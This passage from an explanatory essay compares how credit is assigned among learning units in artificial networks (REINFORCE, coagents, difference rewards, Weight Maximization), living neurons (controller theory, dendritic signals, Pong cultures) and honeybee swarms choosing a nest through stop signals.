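Chung illustrates the noise with a town of 99 people who each flip a coin to vote for one of two unknown mayoral candidates, John and Peter. One resident votes for John, but Peter wins and the economy does badly. If the resident used REINFORCE, they would become more likely to vote for Peter, because a bad year followed their vote for John. The rule still works in the long run because a vote sometimes decides the election. This happens only when the other 98 votes split evenly, which has a probability of about 8 per cent, or about 0.8 per cent in a town of 9,999 people. In all other years, the resident learns from an outcome that their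 vote didn't affect.

A standard way to reduce the noise is to add a "critic", a second network that estimates the expected reward in each situation. The units then learn from the difference between the actual reward and the estimate. This leaves the average update the same and removes the variation caused by some situations being easier than others, but not the variation caused by the other units' random choices.

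That variation grows quickly with the number of units. Suppose that each of n units fires with probability ½ and the reward R is the number of units that fire, so every unit should learn to fire. With a perfect critic, the update for unit i is proportional to (R − n/2) × (uᵢ − ½). The unit's own firing always contributes ¼ to this product, while every other unit contributes either ¼ or −¼ at random. With 100 units, the random part has a standard deviation of about 2.5, ten times the useful part. The unit would have to average about 100 trials to shrink the random part to the size of the useful part. With 10,000 units, it would need about 10,000 trials.

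Chung saw the same problem in simulations of the multiplexer task, in which some of the input bits specify which of the other bits the network must report. Larger networks did better when trained with backpropagation, but networks trained with REINFORCE did best at a quarter of the standard size, with about 16 units in the first hidden layer and 8 in the second (hidden layers lie between the input and the output).

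A small number of coagents can still handle fairly demanding tasks. In *Coagent Networks*, Kostas, Jordan and colleagues (2023) used 40 of them to control a simulated four-legged robot called Ant. The network received 111 numbers about the robot's state and set eight action values. Its policy network learned without backpropagation and reached an average score of 4,187, well above the 2,600 that the researchers associate with a reasonable walk. Standard networks that learned with backpropagation and a popular algorithm called PPO averaged 5,742. PPO has years of engineering behind it, so the use of coagents may not explain the whole difference. Forty coagents are also very few compared with the number of units in a modern network.

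One remedy is to coordinate the units' random choices. If Chung's voters first compare their intended votes and most of them switch to the majority's choice, most will have voted for the winner, so nearly all of them learn the same correct lesson from a bad year. Chung built this into a network by letting the hidden units influence each other for several rounds before settling on their outputs. On a multiplexer task with just over a million possible inputs, these networks learned much faster than networks whose units varied their outputs independently. They even learned faster than networks of similar on-off units that used an approximate form of backpropagation.

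Another remedy is to give each unit a more specific reward. The difference reward for unit i is

Dᵢ = R(u) − R(u with uᵢ replaced by a default output)

The difference reward Dᵢ measures how much the unit's actual output changed the result. The second term doesn't depend on what the unit did, so an output that raises R by some amount raises Dᵢ by the same amount. The unit can therefore gain only through changes that also help the whole. If the default is silence in the example with n units, Dᵢ is 1 when the unit fires and 0 when it doesn't, and all the noise from the other units disappears. In the election, the difference reward would be zero for every resident whose vote didn't decide the result. The second term is hard to find, because the town would have to know how the economy would have done under the other mayor.

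A method in *Hindsight Network Credit Assignment* (2021) makes a similar correction inside the network by crediting each unit for its effect on the units that receive its output. The experiments trained networks with one to three hidden layers of 200 on-off units each to recognise handwritten digits. The method's updates were much less noisy than those of REINFORCE, and it performed better. But both methods did worse with each added layer, so crediting units more precisely didn't remove the difficulty of training deep networks.

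### Ott's experiment with separate neurons

In *Giving Up Control: Neurons as Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Ott (2020) wanted neurons to have their own rewards as well as a shared one. Each neuron in his networks was a separate learner with its own policy. It received information about the task or signals from the previous layer, and either fired or stayed silent. The last layer's activity determined the action in CartPole, a standard exercise in which a moving cart has to keep a pole upright.

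Every neuron received the task reward. In some of the networks, neurons also received four local rewards, which Ott based on observations of the brain's cortex:

- *Activity:* a neuron gained by firing and lost by staying silent.
- *Sparsity:* active neurons gained if the right proportion of the population was active, and lost if it wasn't.
- *Prediction:* a neuron gained if its firing correctly predicted that the next neuron would fire, and lost if the next neuron stayed silent.
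- *Activity trace:* a neuron lost if it was always active or always silent.

The last reward was meant to correct a side effect of the others. Without it, the same group of neurons could meet the sparsity target and correctly predict each other's activity by firing all the time.

Ott ran each type of network ten times. A run ended when the average reward over the last hundred episodes reached 300, or after 20,000 episodes. The table gives the average number of episodes per run.

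| Rewards | One layer | Two layers | Five layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 7,691 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Task and local rewards | 1,480 | 1,910 | 4,824 |
| Local rewards for 1,000 episodes, then both | 1,275 | 3,718 | 4,419 |

No run could last longer than 20,000 episodes, so an average of 20,000 means that all ten runs reached the limit. The networks with two and five layers never met the target with the task reward alone. They met it with the local rewards, although the deeper networks needed more episodes.

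The difference is large, but CartPole is an easy task, and Ott calls the results "very preliminary". Each "neuron" was also a deep neural network, which can do far more than a normal artificial neuron. The results don't show which of the four local rewards mattered. Ott chose the rewards and added one to prevent an outcome he didn't want, so the neurons didn't learn for themselves how to balance their own interests with the group's.

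### Units that compete for influence

Chung gave each hidden unit just one local reward, which depends on how much the later units use its output. If a unit's output is helpful, the units that receive it tend to learn large weights for it. If its output is random noise, their weights for it shrink towards zero. Chung therefore rewarded each hidden unit for increasing the size of its outgoing weights. The reward is

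v · Δv

where v is the list of the unit's outgoing weights and Δv is their latest change. If a unit has one outgoing weight and it grows from 0.5 to 0.6, the reward is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. A change from −0.5 to −0.6 gives the same reward, because a unit can also be useful by inhibiting others.

Only the output unit learns from the task reward. The resulting change in its weights is the reward for the units before it, and so on back through the network. Chung calls this method Weight Maximization. He also recommends weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step. This limits the total weight in the later units, so the earlier units have to compete for it.

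Chung compared the method with REINFORCE and backpropagation on four tasks, with ten runs of each. All the networks had hidden layers of 64 and 32 units. Each score is an average over all training episodes, so a network that learns faster scores higher. Higher scores are better on every task.

| How the hidden units learned | Multiplexer | CartPole | Acrobot | LunarLander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reward (REINFORCE) | 0.29 | 164 | −134 | −94 |
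| Shared reward with less random variation | 0.28 | 364 | −112 | −66 |
| Own outgoing weights | 0.81 | 390 | −97 | 111 |
| Approximate backpropagation, on-off units | 0.76 | 421 | −99 | 48 |
| Backpropagation, continuous units | 0.84 | 412 | −92 | 72 |

The competing units did better than REINFORCE on every task and came close to backpropagation on most of them. Chung's networks made considerable progress on CartPole with a shared reward and two hidden layers, especially when a method from Thomas switched off some of the units' random variation. But they also had a critic, while Ott left learners with critics for future work, so his failures with the task reward may be due partly to the noise in his learning method. Those failures don't show that neurons in several layers need local rewards.

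A unit that increases its outgoing weights doesn't always help the network. Chung derived a condition for when a unit's goal of larger outgoing weights matches the network's goal, and found that it holds exactly only in special cases, such as some networks in which all the relevant functions are made of straight-line pieces. In general it is approximate, with an error that grows with the square of the outgoing weights. The goals of the most influential units can therefore differ most from the network's. Weight decay limits this difference by keeping the weights small, and a small amount of it gave the best results on the multiplexer task.

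### When the best joint action looks bad to each part

Even without noise or competing goals, separate learners can miss the best joint behaviour. Suppose two learners each choose A, B or C without seeing the other's choice, and both receive the same payoff, shown in the table.

| | Partner chooses A | Partner chooses B | Partner chooses C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Choose A** | 8 | −12 | −12 |
| **Choose B** | −12 | 0 | 0 |
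| **Choose C** | −12 | 0 | 0 |

Two learners each choose A, B or C, and the best result is 8, when both choose A. But if the partner chooses at random, A gives an average of (8 − 12 − 12)/3, or about −5.3, while B and C each give −4. Both learners therefore move away from A. As each chooses A less often, the other is more likely to get −12 when it chooses A, so both move further away from it. They end up with a payoff of 0, which neither can improve by changing its own choice alone.

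Following the exact gradient doesn't help. If both partners choose A with probability q and divide the rest equally between B and C, their expected payoff is 32q² − 24q, which is lowest at q = 0.375. Partners who start at random have q = 0.333, below that point, so the gradient leads them to choose A less often. If they had started at 0.4, it would have led them to always choose A, for a payoff of 8. Kostas and colleagues claim only that coagents converge to a locally optimal policy, one that no small change can improve.

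Difference rewards don't solve this problem either, because the subtraction removes noise without changing how the actions rank. With B as the default action and a random partner, A's difference reward averages about −1.3 and B's is 0.

The individual-global-max condition describes what the partners would need. Let Q(a₁, …, aₙ) be the expected reward of a joint action, and let Qᵢ(aᵢ) be the score that part i uses to compare its own actions. The condition is

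argmax Q(a₁, …, aₙ) = (argmax Q₁(a₁), …, argmax Qₙ(aₙ))

where argmax means the action, or combination of actions, with the highest value. If the condition holds, every part can choose the action it scores highest and the group will take the best joint action. In the game above, the condition would hold if both partners gave A a score of 1 and the other actions 0. It fails if they use the averages they get with a random partner.

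Finding such scores is harder than stating the condition. A simple approach assumes that the joint value is the sum of the partners' scores, because each partner then raises the sum by choosing its own best action. But a sum can't represent this game, because the payoffs for A with A and B with B would have to add up to the same total as those for A with B and B with A, and the totals are 8 and −24. When both partners have tried all their actions equally often, the sum that best fits the payoffs values A with A at −6.2 and B with B at −3.6, so both partners still avoid A. A learning system that records the payoff of each combination can avoid this mistake, and the partners could then act separately using the scores it provides. They would control each action but would depend on information about the whole group while they learned.

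### Which parts have interests of their own?

Here, a part has an interest of its own if its learning rule could raise some measure of the part's own success while lowering the success of the whole. A unit in a network trained by backpropagation has no such interest. It has a policy, but the algorithm changes its weights only to reduce the network's error.

Parts that act separately can also be trained together. Hartl, Levin and Zöttl (2024), in *Neuroevolution of Decentralized Decision-Making in N-Bead Swimmers*, simulated a microscopic swimmer made of 3 to 100 beads in a line. Each bead had a small neural network that received the distances to its neighbours, its own and its neighbours' velocities, and a few internal signals shared between neighbours. The network then output a proposed force to stretch or contract the body. All the beads used the same 59 parameters, which an evolutionary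 algorithm selected for the speed of the whole swimmer.

Each bead computed its movements locally, but no bead had a reward, and none could do better by slowing the others down. This approach also made large bodies easier to train, because the number of parameters didn't grow with the number of beads. Earlier studies with one central controller had handled at most ten beads.

The total force on the swimmer had to be zero, and the simulation enforced this in one of two ways. In one version, forces acted in equal and opposite pairs between neighbouring beads. In the other, the simulation subtracted the average of all the proposed forces from each bead's proposal, so every bead's movement depended on the whole body. Local decisions were enough for swimming, but large swimmers were almost ten times as fast in the second version, which gave them some feedback from the whole.

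REINFORCE units and coagents all get the same reward, so a unit can't gain at the group's expense, though it sometimes makes the group worse by learning from noise. A difference reward gives each unit a separate measure of success and still rules out such gains. Chung's competing units and Ott's neurons, by contrast, have interests of their own. For example, one of Ott's neurons gets an activity reward for firing even if its firing makes the pole fall.

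An internal market would give units separate interests and connect them through prices. Units bid for the right to act, and the winner pays the unit that acted before it. The last unit to act receives the reward from the task. Chung mentions a related early method, Holland's bucket brigade algorithm of 1985, which assigned credit through the "strength" of competing rules. Ott refers to earlier work that used auction theory to divide rewards among neurons.

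Suppose that finishing a job earns 10. One unit always succeeds and another succeeds 80 per cent of the time, so the chance to try is worth 10 to the first and 8 to the second. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Each unit does best to bid exactly what the job is worth to it. A lower bid wouldn't reduce the price it pays and could lose it a profitable job, while a higher bid could make it pay more than the job is worth to it. The better finisher therefore wins, pays 8 and keeps 2. The 8 goes to the unit that prepared the job, so credit for the final reward passes back to the earlier step and gives that unit a reason to prepare more jobs.

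The price isn't always a fair measure of a unit's contribution. If only one unit can finish the job, there is no second bid, and the unit that prepared the job gets nothing. Adding an exact copy of the finisher would raise the price to 10. But the two finishers could agree that one will bid nothing and that they will share the profit. They would gain at first, but the preparing unit would no longer have a reason to work, and the whole system would earn less.

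In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) simulated agents with no shared reward. Each agent tries to maximise its own "empowerment", a measure of how much its actions can influence what it will later observe. These agents are much more like separate animals than neurons in a network. When two agents were joined by a tendon, they cooperated if they were similar in strength and formed a dominance hierarchy if they were not. A flock of 125 agents divided into two bands that moved in opposite directions, whereas agents in the standard flocking model, which follow a rule to align with their neighbours, usually settle on a common direction.

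## Do living neurons act on policies of their own?

Ott and Chung wrote their units' rewards into a program, so anyone can look them up. Researchers have to infer what a living neuron regulates, if anything, from its behaviour. A neuron receives signals from other neurons through connections called synapses. The signals raise or lower the voltage across its membrane, and if the voltage rises far enough, the neuron fires a brief pulse called a spike. This input-output rule is a policy in the minimal sense. Researchers have proposed that a neuron also changes the rule to regulate its firing rate, its ability to predict its input, or the state of its surroundings.

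### A steady firing rate

Neurons can bring their activity back towards its usual level after a disturbance raises or lowers it. Neuroscientists call this homeostatic plasticity when it happens through lasting changes to the neurons' synapses or membranes. *Sodium channels implement a molecular leaky integrator that detects action potentials* (2020) describes a related form of regulation in serotonin-releasing neurons of the raphe nuclei, in the brainstem. In these neurons, sodium channels, the pores that let in the current that produces each spike, keep a fading record of recent spikes. This record holds back further firing when the rate has been high. The paper compares this to a thermostat that turns the heating down when a room gets too warm.

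A neuron's target may depend on other cells, much as a thermostat keeps to a temperature that someone else has chosen. *Activity-dependent neuromodulation and calcium homeostasis cooperate* (2026) models a neuron with a feedback loop that senses its output and adjusts how easily certain ions cross its membrane, until the neuron produces a target pattern of activity. The model includes neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine that alter how neurons respond, so the neuron can change its pattern and remain stable. If other cells can shift the target by releasing such a chemical, the target is only partly the neuron's own.

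A target firing rate also doesn't determine most of a neuron's policy. A neuron could average five spikes a second whether it responds to light, to sound or to no particular stimulus.

### Predicting what comes next

*Sequence anticipation and spike-timing-dependent plasticity emerge from a predictive learning rule* (2023) proposes that a neuron learns to predict its input by strengthening each synapse to the degree that its signals predict the neuron's later input. If the same signals keep arriving in the same order, the model neuron starts to fire at the first of them. The rule uses only information available at the neuron itself.

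Brea, Gaál and colleagues (2016), in *Prospective Coding by Spiking Neurons*, modelled a neuron that predicts its own activity. It adjusts its synapses until its present firing rate matches its expected rate over the next few seconds, weighted towards the near future. If a bell regularly comes before something that makes the neuron fire, the bell alone will eventually make it fire.

Both of these are models, but living tissue can also learn to predict. *Ex vivo cortical circuits learn to predict and spontaneously replay temporal patterns* (2025) reports that pieces of cortex did so outside the body, without the rest of the brain. The result is about circuits, so it doesn't show that each neuron makes its own predictions.

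Predicting a signal, even perfectly, doesn't help the animal if the signal is of no use to it. Fiorillo (2008), in *Towards a General Theory of Neural Computation*, proposed that each neuron learns to predict the aspects of the world that are related to future reward. A neuron would then do on a small scale what the whole nervous system does. This would require some information about reward to reach every neuron.

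### The neuron as a controller

Moore, Genkin and colleagues (2024), in *The neuron as a direct data-driven controller*, suggest that neurons try to change their input as well as predict it. A neuron's output affects other neurons and sometimes, through the muscles, the outside world. Some of these effects come back to the neuron as new input. Moore and colleagues treat everything along this loop as the neuron's environment, and suppose that the neuron steers this environment towards a desired state.

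In the simplest version, the neuron repeats four steps:

1. It senses the state of its environment, xₜ.
2. It produces an output uₜ = w × xₜ, where w is the strength of its synapse.
3. The environment moves to a new state, xₜ₊₁ = a × xₜ + b × uₜ.
4. The neuron senses the new state and adjusts w.

Here a is how much of the old state carries over, and b is how much each unit of the neuron's output changes the next state. If the desired state is zero, the best synaptic strength is w = −a/b. For example, if a is 1.2, a disturbance would grow by a fifth at each step without the neuron. If b is −0.5, the best w is 2.4. When the state is 1, the neuron then produces an output of 2.4, and the next state is 1.2 − 1.2 = 0.

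The neuron has no direct information about a or b, but it can choose its output without them if its history is varied enough. Suppose it once stayed silent when the state was 1, and the state rose to 1.2. Another time it produced an output of 1 when the state was 0, and the state fell to −0.5. Adding the first record to 2.4 times the second gives a state of 1, an output of 2.4 and a next state of 0. So the next time the state is 1, the neuron should produce 2.4 to bring the state to 0. Engineers call this direct data-driven control, because the controller uses past data to choose an action without first building a model of its environment. The neuron doesn't have to store every past event, only running totals of how its inputs and outputs have varied together.

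These totals lead to a learning rule that resembles one found in real neurons. Leaving out a positive scaling factor, the best synaptic strength is

w ∼ Σ uₜxₜ − c × Σ uₜxₜ₊₁

where c is usually less than 1. The first sum grows when an input spike comes just before the neuron's own spike, and the second when it comes just after. Experimenters have found the same pattern, called spike-timing-dependent plasticity, in which the first order strengthens a synapse and the second weakens it by a smaller amount. The weakening had been hard to explain, because an input that arrives after a spike can't have caused it. If the neuron is a controller, the late input is useful feedback, since it shows that the neuron's output did not bring the environment to the desired state.

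The theory may also explain some of the noise in the brain. Moore and colleagues simulated a controller and changed a and b after 25 steps. The state was already at zero, so nothing seemed wrong and the controller kept its old setting. When they pushed the state by 0.2 at step 55, it swung far from zero and often became unstable. The controller couldn't adapt because its output had always been the same multiple of the state, so their effects couldn't be separated. Adding random variation to the output, with a standard deviation of only 0.001, solved the problem.

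A similar argument may explain why a neuron's spike timing is more repeatable when its input fluctuates. If an experimenter repeatedly injects the same fluctuating current into a neuron, it fires at almost the same moments each time, whereas with a constant current the timing differs between trials. The usual explanation is random noise in the ion channels, which matters less when the input varies a lot. Moore and colleagues point out that a data-driven controller's output should also become erratic under constant input, because the controller has no varied history to work from.

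A controller that senses only part of its environment has to estimate the rest from its recent inputs and outputs. Moore and colleagues reanalysed recordings from blowflies, fruit flies, salamanders, mice and rats, and found that neurons' responses depended on both their recent inputs and their own past spikes. The influence of those spikes also changed with the kind of input the neuron was receiving. Theories that treat neurons only as efficient encoders of their input do not predict that change.

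Moore and colleagues call each of these explanations "only circumstantial evidence" but argue that together they provide strong support. A more basic limitation is that in the recordings they reanalysed, experimenters had removed the neurons from the feedback loop and supplied the input themselves, so the data can't show that a neuron controls anything. The theory also takes the desired state as given. Researchers are still working out the mechanism. *Spiking neurons as predictive controllers of linear systems* (2026) addresses when a neuron should fire each spike, since standard control methods adjust their output continuously.

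One neuron can plausibly affect a long loop. Moore and colleagues cite experiments in which rodents learned to report the electrical stimulation of a single neuron, and others in which stimulating one neuron in the motor cortex moved the whiskers. But a loop can steady a neuron's activity even if the neuron has no target. *A theory of how active behavior stabilises neural activity* (Buckley and Toyoizumi, 2018) presents a model of whisking in which feedback from the moving whiskers damps the fluctuations of the neurons that drive them. Stable input is therefore weak evidence that a neuron is controlling it.

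### How a neuron could learn what the animal needs

None of these targets is necessarily connected to food or safety, so neurons need some signal about how the animal is doing. Neuromodulators can carry one to large groups of neurons at once, and when they follow a success, they reinforce the neural connections that led to it. Mark Harnett, a neuroscientist at MIT, says in the McGovern Institute's *Neurons receive precisely tailored teaching signals as we learn* (2026) that this kind of learning works but is inefficient, because all the neurons get essentially the same signal. Artificial units that learn by REINFORCE from a shared reward are inefficient for the same reason. The alternative is a separate signal for each neuron, as in backpropagation, but many neuroscientists doubted that living circuits could deliver one.

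To test for such signals, an experimenter has to know which neurons should fire more and which should fire less, and for most behaviour nobody knows this. Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025) assigned these roles themselves in *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*. They chose eight or ten neurons in the retrosplenial cortex of each mouse and divided them at random into two equal groups, P+ and P−. A computer compared the groups' activity and rotated a striped pattern on a screen. More activity in P+ turned the pattern towards a target angle, and more in P− turned it away. A mouse that reached the target within 28 seconds got a drop of sugar water. On the first day the researchers set the target so that the neurons' ordinary activity would reach it about half the time.

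All six mice improved over two weeks. The P+ neurons kept roughly the same level of activity, while the P− neurons became less active. The groups were intermingled and equally active at the start, so the mice couldn't have succeeded by raising or lowering activity across the whole area.

The researchers looked for the teaching signals in the dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives its inputs. They used a fluorescent marker of activity to record each neuron near its cell body and far out along its main dendrite. The two places were usually active together, but the dendrite's response was sometimes larger or smaller than expected from the activity near the cell body. This difference carried a little information about the task. A classifier could use it to tell successful from unsuccessful trials with 57 per cent accuracy from the two seconds before the outcome and 63 per cent from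 the two seconds after, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

More importantly, the signals had opposite signs in the two groups in all six mice. When the pattern was moving towards the target, the dendrites of P+ neurons responded more strongly than expected and those of P− neurons more weakly. When it was moving away, the relationship reversed. A single broadcast signal would have affected both groups in the same direction.

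Francioni and colleagues then used light to activate inhibitory neurons in the outermost layer of the cortex, which suppress the far dendrites. The opposite signals disappeared, and the mice did not learn normally. Learning therefore probably needs activity in the dendrites. But the light also made the recorded neurons active less often, so the loss of learning can't be attributed to the missing signals alone.

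Some neurons that had no effect on the pattern also received these signals, provided their activity was correlated with that of P+ or P− neurons. The brain therefore seems to assign credit only approximately, at least in this task. The signals also followed changes in the error, whereas standard backpropagation uses the error itself. Francioni and colleagues don't know where the signals come from, or to what extent they serve to change synapses or form part of the ongoing computation. These details and numbers come from a January 2025 preprint. *Nature* published the study on 25 February 2026, according to the McGovern Institute.

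The work suggests that neighbouring neurons can get different instructions, depending on what the animal needs from each. This doesn't imply that either neuron has an interest in the sugar water. In a study by other researchers, *Functional reorganization of motor cortex connectivity during learning* (2026), a mouse could bring a reward port within reach only by raising the activity of one chosen neuron above a threshold. The researchers chose a new neuron in each session, so a neuron that controlled the reward one day could have no control over it the next.

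### Neurons that played Pong

Neurons grown in a dish do not control an animal's body. Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022), in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, grew layers of mouse and human cortical neurons on chips that could stimulate them and record their activity. They connected the chips to a simplified version of Pong, a video game in which a paddle has to hit a ball. Eight electrodes signalled the ball's position to the neurons. Activity in some parts of the culture moved the paddle up, and activity in other parts moved it down.

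The cultures received electrical feedback, with no food or dopamine for success. After a hit, every electrode delivered the same predictable burst at 100 pulses a second for a tenth of a second. After a miss, the culture received four seconds of unpredictable stimulation, and the ball restarted in a random direction. Kagan and colleagues took this rule from the free energy principle, which implies that neurons should come to act in ways that avoid unpredictable input.

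Across 399 sessions, the study compared 20-minute games played by living cultures against three controls: chips that held only the nutrient liquid, cultures that moved the paddle without any information about the ball, and a simulation in which random noise moved the paddle. Only the cultures that received the game's signals had longer rallies in the last 15 minutes than in the first five, and by then they also did better than every control.

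The *t* statistic, which divides the average improvement by its statistical uncertainty, was 6.15 for the mouse cultures and 10.44 for the human ones. If the test compared the two periods within each session, the human cultures' average gain was about 0.9 standard deviations, which is sizeable. But the 138 human sessions came from only 11 cultures. The human cultures also started out worse than the empty chips, so part of their gain was recovery from a poor start. And the mouse cultures did not miss the first ball significantly less often than the empty chips.

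A further 486 sessions tested whether the feedback mattered. After a miss, some cultures got the usual stimulation, some got a silent pause, and others got no interruption because the ball just bounced back. Only the first group improved during the session. The silent group still did better than the group with no interruption, which Kagan and colleagues attribute to the ball's unpredictable restart.

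The results fit the idea that neurons avoid surprise, but Kagan and colleagues mention another possible mechanism. The regular burst after a hit may stabilise recently active connections, and the irregular stimulation after a miss may disrupt them. A culture would then keep wiring that worked and lose wiring that didn't, even if no neuron preferred one kind of input to another. One of their measurements also complicates the idea that neurons avoid surprise. After feedback, the cultures' activity was more disordered in the silent condition than after unpredictable stimulation, yet cultures in the silent condition learned less. Kagan and colleagues call the evidence supportive but not conclusive. They also found no robust learning from one day to the next, and the cultures seemed to start again in each session.

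The strongest criticism was of the words "intelligent" and "sentient". *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023), a letter with 30 signatories, challenged the claim that a layer of neurons had displayed either quality. A neuroscientist quoted by the Science Media Centre in October 2022 liked the experiment but described the results as simple circuit responses. Kagan and colleagues' claim to have shown the first goal-directed behaviour of this kind in a dish was also open to question. The review *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction* (2025) describes an earlier experiment by DeMarse and colleagues in which cultured neurons learned to keep a simulated aircraft stable.

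Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023) replied in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* that they had not intended to oversell the work. They had defined "sentient" as responsive to sensory impressions through adaptive internal processes, and said they meant the word in a modest, technical sense. They accepted that their introduction had left out earlier studies that Balci and colleagues identified, and proposed that future papers include glossaries. Their definition does not mention feeling, so much of the dispute is about whether a familiar word should have such a limited meaning. The improvement in the rallies does not depend on how that dispute is resolved.

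In follow-up work, *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* (2025) compared cultures with deep reinforcement learning programs. According to the *Dissociated Neuronal Cultures* review, the neurons learned faster than the programs when training data were limited. *Graph-based representation learning of neuronal dynamics and behavior* (2026) reanalysed Pong recordings from 24 cultures to look for patterns that separate successful from unsuccessful learning.

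*Embodied Neurocomputation* (2026) used a new task in which a culture's activity selected a move left, forward or right. Chips without cells scored about 0.10, far below chance, and did not improve. For one set of the best recordings, the score was 0.39 in the first episode, still 0.39 in the fourth, and 0.53 in the fifth. When the researchers replayed top recordings with the link between activity and moves shuffled, the upward trend disappeared on average. This control is useful, but recordings chosen for doing well with one mapping will tend to do worse with another, whether or not the culture learned anything.

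It can also be hard to separate what the neurons learn from what the software around them learns. In *Evaluating Encoding Strategies for Closed-Loop Classification in Biological Neural Networks* (2026), cultures receive images of handwritten digits as patterns of stimulation. A classifier learns to translate their activity into digits before the cultures get any feedback, which is 100 pulses a second for a right answer and 5 for a wrong one. A right answer may therefore depend as much on the classifier as on the cells.

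### Can a neuron's goal conflict with the animal's?

Neurons adapt to what happens around them, but they could conflict with the animal only if they also had interests of their own, as Chung's competing units did.

Moore and colleagues' theory allows for this. A fuller version of their model penalises output, and the neuron balances that penalty against the error in its environment. The best synaptic strength becomes w = −ab/(b² + r), where r is the penalty on output relative to error. In the earlier example, setting r to 0.25 lowers w from 2.4 to 1.2, so the neuron produces less output but only reduces a disturbance of 1 to 0.6 instead of eliminating it. Whether this would harm an animal depends on what its other neurons do, and Moore and colleagues leave networks of such neurons to future work.

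The experiments show no sign of such a conflict. In Francioni's mice, the P− neurons became less active when the reward required it. A neuron that always defended a fixed firing rate would have resisted this change. In the Pong cultures, people chose both the goal and the feedback. None of these studies measured a neuron's own success separately from success at the task, so none could have detected a neuron gaining at the animal's expense.

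## How do many neurons, or many bees, settle on one action?

Neurons and bees can each follow their own rules, but an animal can turn only one way at a time, and a swarm can move into only one nest. Bennett's theory leaves open how the parts settle on one action, because two policies may suit every part equally well. Horaira's drones used identity numbers to break ties, but bees and neurons don't have these. The honeybee swarm is a good place to look for another solution because bees are large enough to mark with paint and watch.

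### How a swarm finds a home

In spring, several thousand worker bees leave their hive with their mother queen to found a new colony. They cluster near the old hive for a few days while several hundred of the oldest bees, the scouts, look for a nest site, typically a hollow tree. *Multi-agent decision-making dynamics inspired by honeybees* (Gray, Franci and colleagues, 2017) lists the criteria scouts use to judge a site, which include its volume, entrance size and height above the ground. A scout then returns to the cluster and performs a waggle dance, from which other scouts learn where the site is and how good she found it. Some of them visit the site and later dance for it too. When the number of scouts supporting one site reaches a threshold called a quorum, the swarm has chosen. Scouts then make a piping sound that prompts the other bees to warm up for the flight.

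No bee compares all the dances and picks a winner, so dancing alone could leave two good sites with equal support. Seeley, Visscher and colleagues found that scouts also interrupt each other (*Stop Signals Provide Cross Inhibition in Collective Decision-Making by Honeybee Swarms*, 2012). A scout follows a dancer for about three circuits of the dance, head-butts her and vibrates for about a fifth of a second. Biologists already knew this "stop signal" from bees foraging for food. A dancer usually shows no immediate response to one signal, but becomes more likely to stop as the signals accumulate.

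In 109 recorded dances, most of the signals came near the end. This was true even of long dances, which would have had many signals midway if dancers simply received more of them as time went on. Seeley and colleagues concluded that the signals were ending the dances, although they inferred this from timing.

They then took two swarms, one after the other, to an island with no natural nesting hollows and gave each a choice of two identical nest boxes. They painted scouts at one box pink and scouts at the other yellow. While the swarms were still choosing, dancers received 213 stop signals from scouts of the other colour and 24 from scouts of their own. The number of scouts of each colour didn't explain the difference, which remained when the researchers counted signalling bees instead of signals. After the piping began, the pattern disappeared, with 185 signals from the other colour and 210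 from the same one. Stopping all the dances at that stage probably helps gather the scouts for departure.

Two more swarms had only one box, and so no rival site. Before the piping, 26 per cent of their dancers received stop signals, compared with 66 per cent in the swarms with two boxes. The experiment used only four swarms, but the results fit together well. Researchers don't yet know how a scout recognises a bee dancing for a rival site. She may read the location from the dance or smell the site on the dancer. She probably doesn't need the paint, because unpainted scouts in earlier swarms also gave stop signals.

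### Why stop signals break a tie

Seeley and colleagues call this pattern cross-inhibition, because each group suppresses the other. They described it with equations for the share of scouts that support each site. Let x_A and x_B be the shares for sites A and B, and x_U the share that supports neither. The equation for site A is

dx_A/dt = γ_A x_U + ρ_A x_U x_A − α_A x_A − β x_A x_B

The equation for site B has the two letters exchanged, and the three shares add up to 1. The right-hand side has four terms:

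- γ_A x_U is discovery. Uncommitted scouts find the site on their own and begin to support it.
- ρ_A x_U x_A is recruitment. It contains a product because an uncommitted scout has to meet a dancer.
- α_A x_A is abandonment. Supporters lose interest without any signal from other bees.
- β x_A x_B is cross-inhibition. Supporters of B stop dancers for A, who become uncommitted again.

Suppose that both sites have the same quality, v. Pais, Hogan and colleagues (2013), in *A Mechanism for Value-Sensitive Decision-Making*, set the rates of discovery and recruitment equal to v, and the rate of abandonment to 1/v, so scouts join good sites faster and leave them more slowly. Now suppose that site A has a small lead, D = x_A − x_B. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

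dD/dt = (v x_U − 1/v) × D

The stop signals cancel out because each group stops the same number of the other's dancers. The larger group's lead grows only if recruitment outpaces abandonment, which depends on how many scouts are uncommitted. With v = 2, the lead grows if more than a quarter of the scouts are uncommitted. Stop signals break the tie indirectly, by returning bees to the uncommitted pool, from which the larger group recruits more.

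The table compares weak and strong inhibition for two sites with v = 2.

| | Weak inhibition (β = 1) | Strong inhibition (β = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Support for each site in an exact tie | 43% | 32% |
| Uncommitted scouts in an exact tie | 14% | 37% |
| Growth rate of a small lead | −0.22 | +0.23 |
| Where the swarm ends up | 43% for each site | 65% for one site, 10% for the other |

Under weak inhibition, any lead shrinks and the swarm returns to a tie, so with a quorum of 60 per cent the swarm would never choose. Under strong inhibition, an exact tie can still hold, but the smallest lead grows until one site wins, and chance determines which. The change happens at β = 4v³/(v² − 1)², which is about 3.56 for these sites. Mathematicians call this a pitchfork bifurcation, because one stable state gives way to two.

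Scouts also have to direct their stop signals at dancers for the rival site. Seeley and colleagues found that if scouts stopped dancers for both sites indiscriminately, two equal sites would stay tied, because a dancer in the larger group would be as likely to be stopped as a dancer in the smaller one. When scouts target their rivals, a dancer in the larger group is less likely to be stopped, because there are fewer rivals to stop her. An older model, in which scouts convert their rivals directly instead of making them uncommitted, also ends in deadlock if support decays even slightly.

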